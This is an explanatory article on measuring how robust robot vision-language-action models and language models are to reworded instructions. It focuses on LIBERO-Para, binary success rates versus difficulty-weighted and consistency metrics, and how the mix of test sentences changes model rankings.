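# Difficulty-weighted metrics and binary success rate in tests of robustness to reworded inputs

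## Success rate, rewordings and instruction-following robots

Robustness to input variation is how well an AI model maintains its performance when the form of its input changes but the correct response stays the same. The change may be a new camera angle, a typo in a question, or an unfamiliar phrasing of an instruction. Researchers usually measure robustness by altering many test inputs and reporting the share on which the model still succeeds. This success rate counts every alteration equally, whether slight or drastic. A difficulty-weighted metric gives more credit for success on alterations further from the original input.

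To work out a success rate (SR), a tester runs n episodes, each a separate attempt at a task, and scores episode i as yᵢ = 1 if it ends in success and yᵢ = 0 if it does not:

SR = 100 × (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

A model that succeeds in 430 of 500 episodes has a success rate of 86%. This rate doesn't account for how hard each episode was or how close each failure came to success.

Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, write the same quantity as an expected value, S(m, c) = E[Y | m, c], where m is the model, c the test conditions and Y the 0-or-1 outcome of an episode. The success rate can depend heavily on c. In one set of tasks, two robot models, X-VLA and π0.5, both succeeded from about 98% of the standard start positions. When Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, to spots where a different model usually succeeded,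 X-VLA's rate fell to 22.1% and π0.5's to 89.5%.

The wording of an instruction is also one of the test conditions. A rewording, or paraphrase, asks for the same thing in different words. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" should get the same answer from a language model. "Turn on the stove" and "turn on the range" should get the same movement from a robot in a kitchen with one cooker. "Turn off the stove" is an even smaller edit, but it isn't a rewording because it calls for a different response. Language models show some of this sensitivity to wording. Ide and colleagues note that how the models compare with one another depends on the format of the prompt. Robots allow a cleaner test in one respect, because success is a physical outcome and nobody has to grade prose.

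### Robots that take written instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers build most VLA models by taking a vision-language model already trained on a large collection of images and text and training it further to produce movements. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) describes a set-up in which the model receives the instruction, one image from a front camera, one from a wrist camera, and the arm's current position. At each step, it outputs seven numbers that encode a change in the gripper's position and orientation and a command to open or close it. The simulated arm takes twenty of these seven-number sets a second, and a VLA model usually predicts several sets at a time.

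Before a model can work in a particular kitchen or laboratory, developers fine-tune it by continuing its training on recordings of the tasks they want done. Each recording, or demonstration, pairs camera images with the movements of an arm under human control, and includes the task's instruction as text. The model learns to reproduce the operator's movements. Recordings take work to make, so the sets are small. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark on which most VLA developers now report scores, supplies 50 demonstrations per task, which human experts recorded by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. All 50 carry the same sentence, so the model sees only one wording of the instruction for a task such as turning on the stove.

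In *LIBERO-Para*, a benchmark of reworded robot instructions, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspect that this imbalance is harmful. The words "range" and "cooktop" presumably appeared many times in the underlying vision-language model's original training data. Fine-tuning on a small dataset with fixed phrasing can tie the robot's movements to the exact sentence and weaken some of that broader knowledge.

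LIBERO runs entirely in simulation, which makes success easy to define. For each task, Liu and colleagues defined the goal as a set of logical conditions on the simulated objects, such as On(A, B) for "A is on B". The simulator checks these conditions after every control step and ends the episode as a success once all of them hold, as *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes. A success scores 1. An episode that runs out of time scores 0, whether the arm dropped a bowl at the edge of the stove or never moved. The usual protocol, which *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) follows, is 50 episodes per task, so a set of ten tasks yields 500 binary scores.

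The checker uses only the state of the objects to determine success, so a tester can replace the instruction "turn on the stove" with any other wording without changing the success criterion.

### Ten tasks in one scene

Developers mostly report results on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. LIBERO-Goal is the useful one for testing language because its ten tasks share the same objects in the same layout, so the camera images at the start don't show which task the robot has to do. In three of the tasks the robot puts the bowl somewhere (on the plate, on the stove, on top of the cabinet), and in two it moves the wine bottle, to the rack or to the cabinet top. The other five are to open the middle drawer, to open the top drawer and put the bowl in it, to push the plate to the front of the stove, to put the cream cheese in the bowl, and to turn on the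 stove. Liu and colleagues designed the suite to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries over knowledge of motions and behaviours, so its value for testing language is something of a by-product.

In other tests, a model often does not need the instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm followed nearly the same path as before, picking up the salad dressing and moving towards the basket. They concluded that the policy is largely insensitive to the meaning of its instructions and that the images trigger a memorised movement.

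That conclusion holds for scenes whose layout identifies the task, but it needs to be narrowed for other scenes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) sets the instruction against the scene. One kind of policy carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, and in 0% where the layout identified it. Training plausibly explains this result. If the layout predicts the task in every demonstration, the instruction adds no information, and the policy isn't rewarded for using it.

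On LIBERO-Goal, the instruction does add information that models use. Ide and colleagues tested eight VLA models on LIBERO-Goal tasks but gave them the instruction for a different task in the suite. The models completed the instructed task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never completed the task under evaluation. With an empty instruction, every model succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes, about the rate a policy could reach by always carrying out the same one of the ten tasks.

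*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that a model called OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success on the Object suite with blank instructions, which agrees with the salad-dressing case. But it also reports a significant loss only on the Long suite, which implies no significant loss on LIBERO-Goal. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so it is hard to see how a model could pick out the right one without any words. Ide and colleagues did not include OpenVLA-OFT in their blank-instruction test, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but theirs is what the suite's design would lead one to expect.

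LIBERO-Goal also uses a single name for each object throughout its ten instructions, as Kim and colleagues point out. The stove, for example, is always "the stove". Fine-tuning on these sentences never connects the word "range" with the appliance in the picture, so a model that responds correctly to "turn on the range" must draw on what it learned before fine-tuning.

### What a score on familiar sentences measures

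Kim and colleagues collected LIBERO-Goal scores for seven VLA configurations. Six scored between 96.1% and 98.8%. The seventh, a version of π0.5 in which they fine-tuned the part that generates movements but not the vision-language part, scored 78.6%. The high scores may overstate the models' ability, because the test reuses the training sentences word for word, along with the same objects and background. According to Zhou and colleagues, the test differs from training only by slight shifts in the objects' starting positions.

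A model needs no language to reach a score like that. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) built a policy with 0.54 million parameters that cannot read text. Instead of an instruction, it takes a task number, which selects one of 40 learned vectors from a table, one for each task in the four suites. The policy succeeded in 95.05% of 2,000 episodes. A variant with a simpler method of generating movements reached 95.75%, which Arora and colleagues cite as 95.8%. On LIBERO-Goal alone, the two versions scored 96.4% and 97.4%, in the same range as VLA models more than a thousand times their size.

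Sendai and colleagues also checked that the policy's success depended on the table. In a slightly larger version of the policy, with 0.99 million parameters, they shuffled the task numbers within each suite without changing anything else. Success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. When they gave every task in a suite the number of that suite's first task, success on LIBERO-Goal was 10.0%, exactly the rate that one correct task in ten would produce.

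In their original experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded task descriptions with encodings of strings like "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference on the Long suite. They attributed this to the sentence encodings serving as labels for telling tasks apart.

The MINERVA result shows that the standard test cannot distinguish a model that treats sentences as bare labels from one that understands the language. It does not prove that large VLA models treat sentences this way. It also suggests that small differences between scores near the top of the scale mean little. With 500 episodes and a true success rate of 98%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. Retraining the 0.99-million-parameter policy from three different random seeds gave four-suite averages from 94.60% to 96.75%.

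Some VLA models do behave as though the instruction were close to a label. The clearest case is SmolVLA, a small model with openly available weights. It does respond to instructions, since it completed the named task in 82.8% of episodes in the swapped-instruction test by Ide and colleagues. But when they added two irrelevant adverbs, such as "instead presumably", to the end of the correct instruction, its success rate dropped from 77.6% to 16.0%. The same change did not lower X-VLA's success rate (97.6% before, 98.8% after).

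Arora and colleagues found a similar effect in the benchmark's software. Some modified copies of LIBERO take the instruction from a text field where five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks are worded differently, for example "open the middle layer of the drawer", so anyone who ran the benchmark from such a copy was unknowingly running a rewording test. On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 episodes with the usual sentences and in 11 of 50 with the text from the field. Arora and colleagues' own model, which they had trained to handle rewordings, fell from 46 to 28. On the deliberate rewordings of LIBERO-Para, SmolVLA's success rate falls to 8%.

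A success rate of 8% is easy to interpret, but most of the larger models score in the middle, passing many rewordings and failing many others. Suppose that a robot turns on the stove when told to "carefully turn on the stove" but does nothing useful when a person asks "Is the range hot yet?", a hint that Kim and colleagues include among their rewordings. To summarize several thousand such results in a single number, the tester could report the plain success rate, which counts the two sentences equally. The tester could also weight each success by how far the rewording is from the original sentence, so that acting on the hint about the range would have earned the robot much more than handling the added "carefully". The most developed version of this weighting is PRIDE, a score that Kim and colleagues published together with LIBERO-Para in March 2026.

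## How the test set of reworded instructions is built and checked

Weighting successes by difficulty requires test sentences that differ from the original instruction in known ways but still describe the same task. The weights are based on those differences. If a rewording changes the task, a robot that correctly follows the new sentence scores 0, and a heavier weight on that sentence makes the error worse.

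Kim and colleagues found two problems with earlier robot benchmarks. CALVIN and LADEV reword whole instructions without recording what kind of change each rewording makes. LangGap changes what the robot should do, for example which object to grasp, so its altered sentences are not rewordings.

LIBERO-Para starts from the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions and changes only the text, so a tester can trace a failure to the wording. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, traced failures this way in VLA-Adapter, a small VLA model. They ran the model on original and reworded instructions under identical conditions. During the reworded runs, they replaced one internal signal, the output of the language backbone just before the last block of the movement generator, with the same signal from the original run. This raised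 the success rate from 60% to 96%.

### Two axes and 43 types

Kim and colleagues vary two parts of an instruction, the action and the object it applies to. The object axis has three types of change and the action axis has ten. Their own examples all start from "Turn on the stove":

| Axis | Type of change | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Added descriptor | Turn on the gas stove |
| Object | Contextual synonym | Turn on the cooktop |
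| Object | Habitual synonym | Turn on the cooker |
| Action (lexical) | Added adverb | Carefully turn on the stove |
| Action (lexical) | Contextual synonym | Switch on the stove |
| Action (lexical) | Habitual synonym | Fire up the stove |
| Action (structural) | Coordination | Go to the stove and turn it on |
| Action (structural) | Subordination | Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot |
| Action (indirect) | Need statement | I need the stove turned on |
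| Action (indirect) | Embedded imperative | Could you turn on the stove? |
| Action (indirect) | Permission request | May I have the stove turned on? |
| Action (indirect) | Question | Is the stove heating up? |
| Action (indirect) | Hint | The stove is still off |

A habitual synonym is a generally accepted one, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". A contextual synonym is a word that can replace the original in this setting, such as "container" for "bowl".

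Each object type can also be combined with each action type, for a total of 3 + 10 + (3 × 10) = 43 types, or cells. "Activate the cooktop" changes the verb and the noun. "Is the range hot yet?" keeps none of the original's content words.

The labels are less precise than the grid suggests. "Is the range hot yet?" is labeled a hint, although it is a question and looks much like "Is the stove heating up?", which is labeled a question. The type also doesn't determine how many nouns change. "Put the bowl on top of the sideboard" renames one of its two objects, while "put the cheese spread in the vessel" renames both. Sentences of the same type can therefore be at quite different distances from their originals, which is a reason to measure each sentence separately instead of giving each type a fixed weight.

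### Where the types come from

The lexical and structural types come from the Extended Paraphrase Typology, a list of 26 kinds of change that *ETPC* (Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó, 2018) introduced along with a corpus of annotated sentence pairs. Kim and colleagues kept five of them and used three (addition and the two kinds of synonym) on both axes.

The indirect forms come from Ervin-Tripp's *Is Sybil there?* (1976), which found that speakers of American English choose the form of a request according to factors such as rank, familiarity and how likely the listener is to comply. The study distinguishes six forms, from "I need a match" to "The matches are all gone". Kim and colleagues dropped the plain imperative because the original instructions already have that form.

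A type of rewording qualified only if it suited short commands, preserved the meaning, respected the visual and spatial constraints of the scene and sounded natural. Passives failed because they make unnatural commands. Negation overlaps with replacing a word by its opposite, which tends to produce awkward or unintended requests. Deletion often removes something essential from a sentence as short as "turn on the stove", or leaves it ungrammatical.

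Kim and colleagues also left out spelling changes as too slight to count as meaningful variation. That judgement looks doubtful for robots that take typed instructions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate set of rewordings for the LIBERO suites that included typos and odd capitalisation. On the Spatial suite, rewordings with these changes lowered the success rate of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA model, by 28.8 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for simple word substitutions. Some of the sentences with typos also changed the wording, so spelling may not account for the whole drop.

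Kim and colleagues also excluded the typology's changes of sentence mood, such as turning a command into a question, because these may alter the force of the command. This seems inconsistent with the final set, which includes questions and hints from Ervin-Tripp's list. People disagreed most about the meaning of these forms.

### Writing the sentences

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, wrote the rewordings and did the first round of checking, in four stages:

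1. Gemini writes rewordings of one type at a time, changing only the action or only the object.
2. Under a separate prompt, Gemini checks each sentence and discards any that changes the meaning, sounds unnatural or alters something outside its type.
3. Gemini merges accepted action rewordings with accepted object rewordings of the same instruction. From one sentence that says "grab" for "pick" and another that says "container" for "bowl", it writes a third that uses both.
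4. Gemini checks the merged sentences and rejects any in which only the action or only the object has changed.

The prompts forbid added details of colour, size, shape, material or position, and require singular nouns to stay singular. They also forbid names that could fit another object in the scene. "Cupboard" is acceptable for the cabinet, but "dish" is not, because it could mean the plate or the bowl.

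Kim and colleagues split the work this way to keep each request to the model simple. But they used the same model for every role, so it probably couldn't detect some kinds of errors in its own sentences. They also reviewed all the sentences by hand.

Some ambiguous sentences still got through. Arora and colleagues list rewordings that their model mistook for a different LIBERO-Goal task. Among them, "gently put the vessel on top of the sideboard" means putting the bowl on the cabinet, while "deliberately put the vessel on top of the cupboard" means putting the wine bottle there. Neither sentence specifies which object to pick up. The model interpreted the second "vessel" as the bowl, which was reasonable, but the episode counted as a failure. The rule that excluded "dish" should also have excluded "vessel".

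Hints cause a similar problem. "The stove is still clear" is meant to tell the model to put the bowl on the stove, and "the food is ready to be cooked on the stove" is meant to tell it to turn the stove on. The model swapped these two tasks, and a person who hadn't seen the original instructions might well do the same.

### What the set contains

The finished set has 4,092 rewordings. Of these, 870 change only the action, 259 change only the object, and 2,963 (about 72%) change both. Kim and colleagues aimed for roughly 100 sentences per cell and got 74 to 100. Each of the ten original instructions has 386 to 423 rewordings.

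This even spread comes from the design and doesn't reflect how often people use each form. Summed across the cells, 1,919 sentences (47%) use one of the five indirect forms, including 757 questions and hints. In 52% of the sentences, a synonym replaces the name of an object. Even a plain success rate on LIBERO-Para therefore depends on the designers' chosen mix of sentences. Someone who expects mostly direct commands from users would want to weight the sentences differently.

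### What the annotators accepted

To check that the rewordings kept the original meaning, Kim and colleagues gave 15 annotators a random sample of 205 pairs of original and reworded instructions, 5% of the set. Some annotators were researchers who knew the field, and others were volunteers with no expertise. For each pair, they answered yes or no to whether the rewording would lead to the same successful behaviour as the original in the LIBERO-Goal starting scene.

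The 15 annotators answered yes 94.18% of the time. A majority accepted 204 of the 205 pairs (99.51%), and at least 12 of the 15 (80%) accepted 183 pairs (89.27%).

Kim and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees. They preferred it to the better-known kappa coefficients, which can be low when nearly all answers are the same, even if the annotators rarely disagree. The AC1 was 0.854, which they call strong agreement.

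That AC1 is high mostly because the annotators rarely said no. For yes-or-no answers, chance agreement in AC1 is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers, or about 11% here. Annotators who each said yes to a random 94% of the pairs would agree 89% of the time, giving an AC1 of (0.89 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.88.

Of the 205 pairs, 22 received four or more "no" answers. If the "no" answers had fallen at random, only about two pairs would have received that many, so the annotators' doubts were concentrated on particular sentences. If the sample is representative, about 440 of the 4,092 rewordings would fall short of 80% agreement.

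In most of the 22 disputed pairs, the rewording turns the command into a suggestion, a statement or an indirect request. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how people interpret such forms, not to a distortion of the meaning. That distinction matters little for a robot, which has to work out whether "Is the stove heating up?" is a request to turn on the stove or a question about it.

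The pattern also fits what Ervin-Tripp found. Listeners understand most requests without first working through the literal meaning, so they have no trouble with "Could you turn on the stove?" The exceptions are some hints and questions that do not mention what the speaker wants. Kim and colleagues prompted Gemini to write sentences of this kind.

The annotators also had an easier job than the robot, because they saw the original instruction next to the rewording, while the robot gets only the rewording. The word "vessel" looks like an acceptable synonym when it appears beside "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet".

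A stricter reader might reject many more sentences. In the set that Li and colleagues built, a language model also wrote the rewordings, and a second one judged whether they kept the meaning. One of the human authors then read 240 that had passed and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. The 32% does not apply to LIBERO-Para, because the sentences were different and only one person judged them, but it shows that a language model acting as the judge can accept many rewordings that a human reader rejects. The errors had little effect on Li and colleagues' results. When they kept only the pairs judged equivalent, every measured loss of success stayed within its original 95% interval.

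Such errors affect a weighted score more, because the doubtful sentences tend to be far from the original. Paraphrase distance, the weight that PRIDE uses, averages 0.03 for an added adverb and 0.42 for a question that also replaces the object's name with a habitual synonym. One success on such a question therefore counts as much as 14 successes on sentences with an added adverb. The robot cannot answer questions in the simulator, so a tester can reasonably require it to act. In a real kitchen, though, it may be a mistake for a robot to switch on the cooker because someone asked whether it was hot.

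### A narrow sample of language

All 4,092 sentences are rewordings of ten instructions. Arora and colleagues point out that a system might do well by matching each sentence to the closest of the ten originals and passing that original to an existing policy, with no broader grasp of language. They did not test this. Li and colleagues tried the matching step on the Spatial suite, and it failed for a quarter of the structural rewordings, so matching isn't trivial even with few candidates.

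The set also makes only one type of change per axis. The design excludes an ordinary sentence such as "Could you carefully switch on the stove?" because it combines an indirect form, an adverb and a new verb on the action axis. On the object axis, the ban on colour and position excludes phrases such as "the bowl on the left", which people often use to point things out. A language model wrote every sentence. Li and colleagues' set has the same weakness, and they say that phrasings written by people would make a stronger test.

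These choices affect the results. OpenVLA-OFT loses about 33 percentage points on LIBERO-Para but only 10.4 on Li and colleagues' rewordings of the same ten instructions. Those rewordings never change what an object is called. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested models on both LIBERO-Para and the language condition of LIBERO-Plus, and likewise concludes that a single figure for language robustness would depend substantially on how the testers built the rewordings.

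All of these tests ran in simulation. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the same weaknesses appear on physical robots, where images, physics and sensor noise differ.

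## What a pass/fail average hides

A success rate over reworded instructions is a weighted average, and whoever builds the test sets the weights. Suppose rewordings of type k make up a share wₖ of the episodes, and the model succeeds in sₖ per cent of them. With K types in all,

SR = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The s values depend on the model. The w values depend on how many sentences of each type the designer decided to include.

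OpenVLA-OFT's overall success rate depends heavily on the w values. Kim and colleagues tested a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal alone, which succeeded on 90.0% of the rewordings that keep the object's name and 41.7% of those that replace it with a synonym. Its overall success rate would be 65.9% on a test split evenly between the two kinds, 51.4% if only 20% of the sentences kept the name, and 80.3% if 80% did.

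LIBERO-Para's own mix, in which 48% of the sentences keep the name, gives 64.9%, close to the published 64.7%.

The table applies two of these mixes to all seven configurations, including the partly fine-tuned π0.5, labelled "expert-only".

| Model | Name kept (%) | Name changed (%) | Gap (points) | SR if 80% keep the name | SR if 20% keep the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (mixed) | 90.4 | 39.4 | 51.0 | 80.2 | 49.6 |
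| OpenVLA-OFT (goal) | 90.0 | 41.7 | 48.3 | 80.3 | 51.4 |
| VLA-Adapter | 66.2 | 29.1 | 37.1 | 58.8 | 36.5 |
| X-VLA | 80.2 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 73.4 | 52.9 |
| π0.5 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 32.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.4 | 63.8 | 25.6 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| π0.5 (expert-only) | 50.0 | 30.2 | 19.8 | 46.0 | 34.2 |

The mix can change which model looks better. OpenVLA-OFT (goal) beats X-VLA by about seven points on the first mix and loses to it by 1.5 points on the second. They swap places when about 31% of the sentences keep the name. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 comes first on both mixes, so the designer's choice of mix doesn't determine every ranking.

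### Breaking the score down by type

The simplest remedy is to publish the separate success rates:

sₖ = 100 × (successes on type k) / (episodes of type k)

Readers can then apply weights that suit their own users.

In LIBERO-Para, new object names cause a lot of the drop in success. Success rates are 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when the instruction renames the object, and fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks did not narrow this gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that verbs matter less because a tabletop robot has few possible movements, and each object allows only some of them. An object can have many names, but a model that has found the stove can often guess what to do with it.

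π0.5 (expert-only) has the smallest drop in success rate, 19.8 points, but it starts from 50.0%, so it loses 40% of its successes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 drops by more points but loses 29% of its successes.

Changes to the action wording also lower success. Averaged over the seven configurations, the rates are:

| Action wording | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.7 |
| Added adverb | 70.1 |
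| Habitual synonym for the verb | 66.5 |
| Contextual synonym for the verb | 64.7 |
| "Could you …?" | 64.2 |
| Subordination | 62.7 |
| Need statement | 58.6 |
| Coordination | 57.3 |
| Permission request | 57.3 |
| Hint | 48.4 |
| Question | 48.1 |

The 82.7% probably includes runs on the original sentences, so the rate for rewordings alone would be a little lower. About half of the questions and hints also rename an object, so the 48% partly reflects the renaming. In the worst of the 43 cells, where a hint also uses a habitual synonym for the object, average success is 30.4%.

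Averaging over models also hides differences between them. Questions and hints are the hardest action types on average, but not for OpenVLA-OFT. Its two versions succeed on about 60% of questions but only about 50% of coordinated commands, such as "Go to the stove and turn it on". Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeds on 82% of the coordinated commands.

A finer breakdown would show more of what the average hides, but its numbers would be noisier. A cell has about 100 sentences, so the standard error for one model with a success rate near 50% is about five percentage points. Kim and colleagues ran every sentence with five random seeds, but repeating a sentence gives little information about other sentences of its type.

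Kim and colleagues examined how episodes failed, which a breakdown by wording doesn't show. They averaged the gripper's path over the successful episodes of each task and measured how far each failed path strayed from that average. If a failed path strayed no further than the most distant successful one, they counted the failure as poor execution, and otherwise as a wrong plan. Even by this lenient standard, wrong plans made up 79.5% to 95.5% of failures. π0.5 (expert-only) had the lowest share. In 12.5% of all its episodes, the arm followed roughly the right path but still failed, compared with 5.2% or less for the other models.

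### The drop from the original wording

A clumsy model fails many reworded instructions that it has understood. Its raw success rate combines two abilities, recognising the task in new words and carrying it out. Subtracting from the score on the original sentences separates them:

drop = SR(original) − SR(reworded)

VLA-Adapter looks more robust than π0.5 (expert-only) on LIBERO-Para, where it scores 46.3% to 39.1%, but its success rate drops more when instructions are reworded. It falls 51.9 points from 98.2% on the original sentences, while π0.5 (expert-only) falls 39.5 points from 78.6%. When π0.5 (expert-only) fails on an original sentence like "turn on the stove", rewording can't be the cause.

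Comparing drops in points favours weak models, because a model that starts at 30% cannot lose more than 30 points. Dividing the reworded score by the original score avoids this. By that ratio, π0.5 (expert-only) keeps 50% of its successes and VLA-Adapter 47%. So VLA-Adapter is seven points ahead, 12 points behind or roughly level, depending on which summary is used. The ratio is probably the fairest of the three for models with such different starting points.

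Both versions still depend on the mix of rewordings in the test. For OpenVLA-OFT (goal), which scored 97.9% on the original sentences, the drop is 17.6 points if 80% of the rewordings keep the object's name and 46.5 points if 20% do.

An average over several tasks can also hide which tasks are affected. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the task instruction away from the sentence that a language model had to classify. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points in all ten combinations of five models and two classification benchmarks. The same change made no difference on two reasoning benchmarks. An average over all four benchmarks would understate the overall drop in classification and suggest a drop in reasoning where there was none.

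### The worst case over one item's variants

A user who phrases a request once may care whether the model can handle any reasonable phrasing. For an item i with k variants, scored yᵢ₁ to yᵢₖ, the worst-case score is

Wᵢ = min(yᵢ₁, yᵢ₂, …, yᵢₖ)

An item's binary success score equals 1 only if the model succeeds on every variant of the item, and the tester averages these scores over all items. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses this rule under the name reliable@k for groups of closely related prompts. When k = 1, reliable@k is ordinary accuracy.

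*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting the worst and best cases alongside the average. The best case counts an item as correct if at least one wording succeeds. A wide gap between best and worst means the model can often produce the right answer but doesn't do so reliably. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), which tests clinical language models, scores this gap by subtracting the worst result from the best for each question. The score is 0 if all wordings give the same result and 1 if any differ. A model that gets every wording wrong also scores 0, the best possible value, so the score should be reported alongside accuracy.

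A model may fail a prompt on one run and pass it on the next, so chance can look like sensitivity to wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) deals with this by running each prompt four times. It has 136 families of four prompts, and the prompts in each family share the same logic. One measure requires a model to pass all four prompts in a family on a single run of each, and a stricter one requires it to pass all four on every run.

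Worst-case scores fall as the number of variants grows. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each variant, it has a 66% chance of passing all four in a set of four and a 35% chance of passing all ten in a set of ten. LIBERO-Para has at least 386 rewordings of each LIBERO-Goal instruction, so every model would almost certainly score 0 on all ten tasks. A single faulty rewording, such as "put the vessel on top of the cupboard", is also enough to fail an item, so the worst-case score would reflect mistakes in the test as much as mistakes by the model.

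### Consistency across variants

Consistency measures use all of an item's variants and ask how much the results differ. In 2024, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, defined paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θᵢ is the share of problem i's wordings that the model gets right, then

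P_C = average over i of [θᵢ² + (1 − θᵢ)²]

They illustrate it with three patterns of results that all have 80% accuracy. If the model gets every wording right for 80% of the problems and every wording wrong for the rest, P_C is 1, and rewording explains none of the errors. If it gets 80% of the wordings right for every problem, P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and rewording may explain all of the errors. The third pattern lies between these two.

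For an accuracy of A, P_C cannot be lower than 1 − 2A(1 − A). A model with 95% accuracy therefore scores 0.905 even if its errors are spread as evenly as possible, which would be a good result for a model with 70% accuracy. Comparing P_C makes sense mainly between models of similar accuracy.

To estimate P_C, Srikanth and colleagues collected ParaNLU, 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 everyday reasoning problems. They also had two language models write rewordings and checked all of these by hand. On three of the four source datasets, RoBERTa, the model under test, was more consistent on the automatic rewordings than on the human ones, which varied more in vocabulary and grammar. LIBERO-Para is entirely machine-written, so it may be easier than real speech in this respect, although its questions and hints are substantial rewordings.

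A later measure, XParaCon, uses the spread of accuracy. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, puts each multiple-choice question in three wordings, the original and two by language models, with the answer options in eight different orders. For question i, STDᵢ is the standard deviation of the three accuracies, and

XParaCon = −log₂(average of STDᵢ)

Higher XParaCon scores mean greater consistency, and each extra point halves the average spread. On mathematical questions, Mistral-7B scores 2.728 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 1.924, so Mistral is much more consistent by this measure. However, it answers only 34.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for Llama. Training on rewordings raised Llama's XParaCon score on these questions to 2.316 but lowered its accuracy to 68.5%.

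The comparison is also unfair to Llama because of how Choi chose the questions. Choi first ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 31,600 questions and kept about a third of them, those on which its results varied with the wording. The benchmark therefore consists of questions on which that model is inconsistent, and unsurprisingly it has the lowest XParaCon of the ten models on both halves of the test. XParaCon is meant to show what the average hides, but it also depends on the mix of questions in the test.

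Both consistency measures still treat all wordings alike, which PRIDE's weights are meant to change.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Brittlebench applies several of these ideas to language models at a larger scale. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of existing benchmarks in four ways:

- word-level noise, such as typos, split words and extra spaces
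- padding with quotation marks, spaces or new lines
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- rewordings by GPT-4o

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, all from before 2026, were tested on the altered questions. Average performance fell by up to about 21%.

For each model and benchmark, they split the variance of the 0-or-1 results into a part due to the items, some of which are simply harder, and a part due to the alterations:

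brittleness = V(prompt) / [V(item) + V(prompt)]

V(prompt) is the average variance within an item, and it lowers P_C, since P_C = 1 − 2V(prompt). Alterations account for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance. A high share doesn't imply many errors. A model that is right 99% of the time, with its few errors spread thinly across items, would have a brittleness close to 1.

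The choice of alteration makes a large difference. The table gives the drop in percentage points for the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
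| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Rewording barely lowers the language models' scores, except for GPT-5's. Robots' scores fall far more on LIBERO-Para, perhaps because fine-tuning has shown them only one sentence per task. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the language models may have done well because GPT-4o put the questions into more standard language, which made them easier. The ParaNLU finding on human and automatic rewordings is consistent with this explanation.

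A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two neighbours is enough to count as a change. The rank correlation with the original order is more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or new lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 after milder changes such as splitting words.

### Two language tests, two orders

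The ranking of robot models also changes from test to test. *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, from September 2026, compares six released models. Four are VLA models, and two (FastWAM and Cosmos Policy) are world-action models, which also draw on learned predictions of video or of how a scene will change. Each model ran three times on standard LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para without further training. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

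| Model | Standard LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus, language condition (%) | LIBERO-Para (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 91.1 (1) | 82.2 (1) |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 89.1 (2) | 70.5 (5) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 89.0 (3) | 75.7 (2) |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 86.0 (4) | 71.3 (4) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 (5) | 74.3 (3) |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 67.0 (6) | 51.2 (6) |

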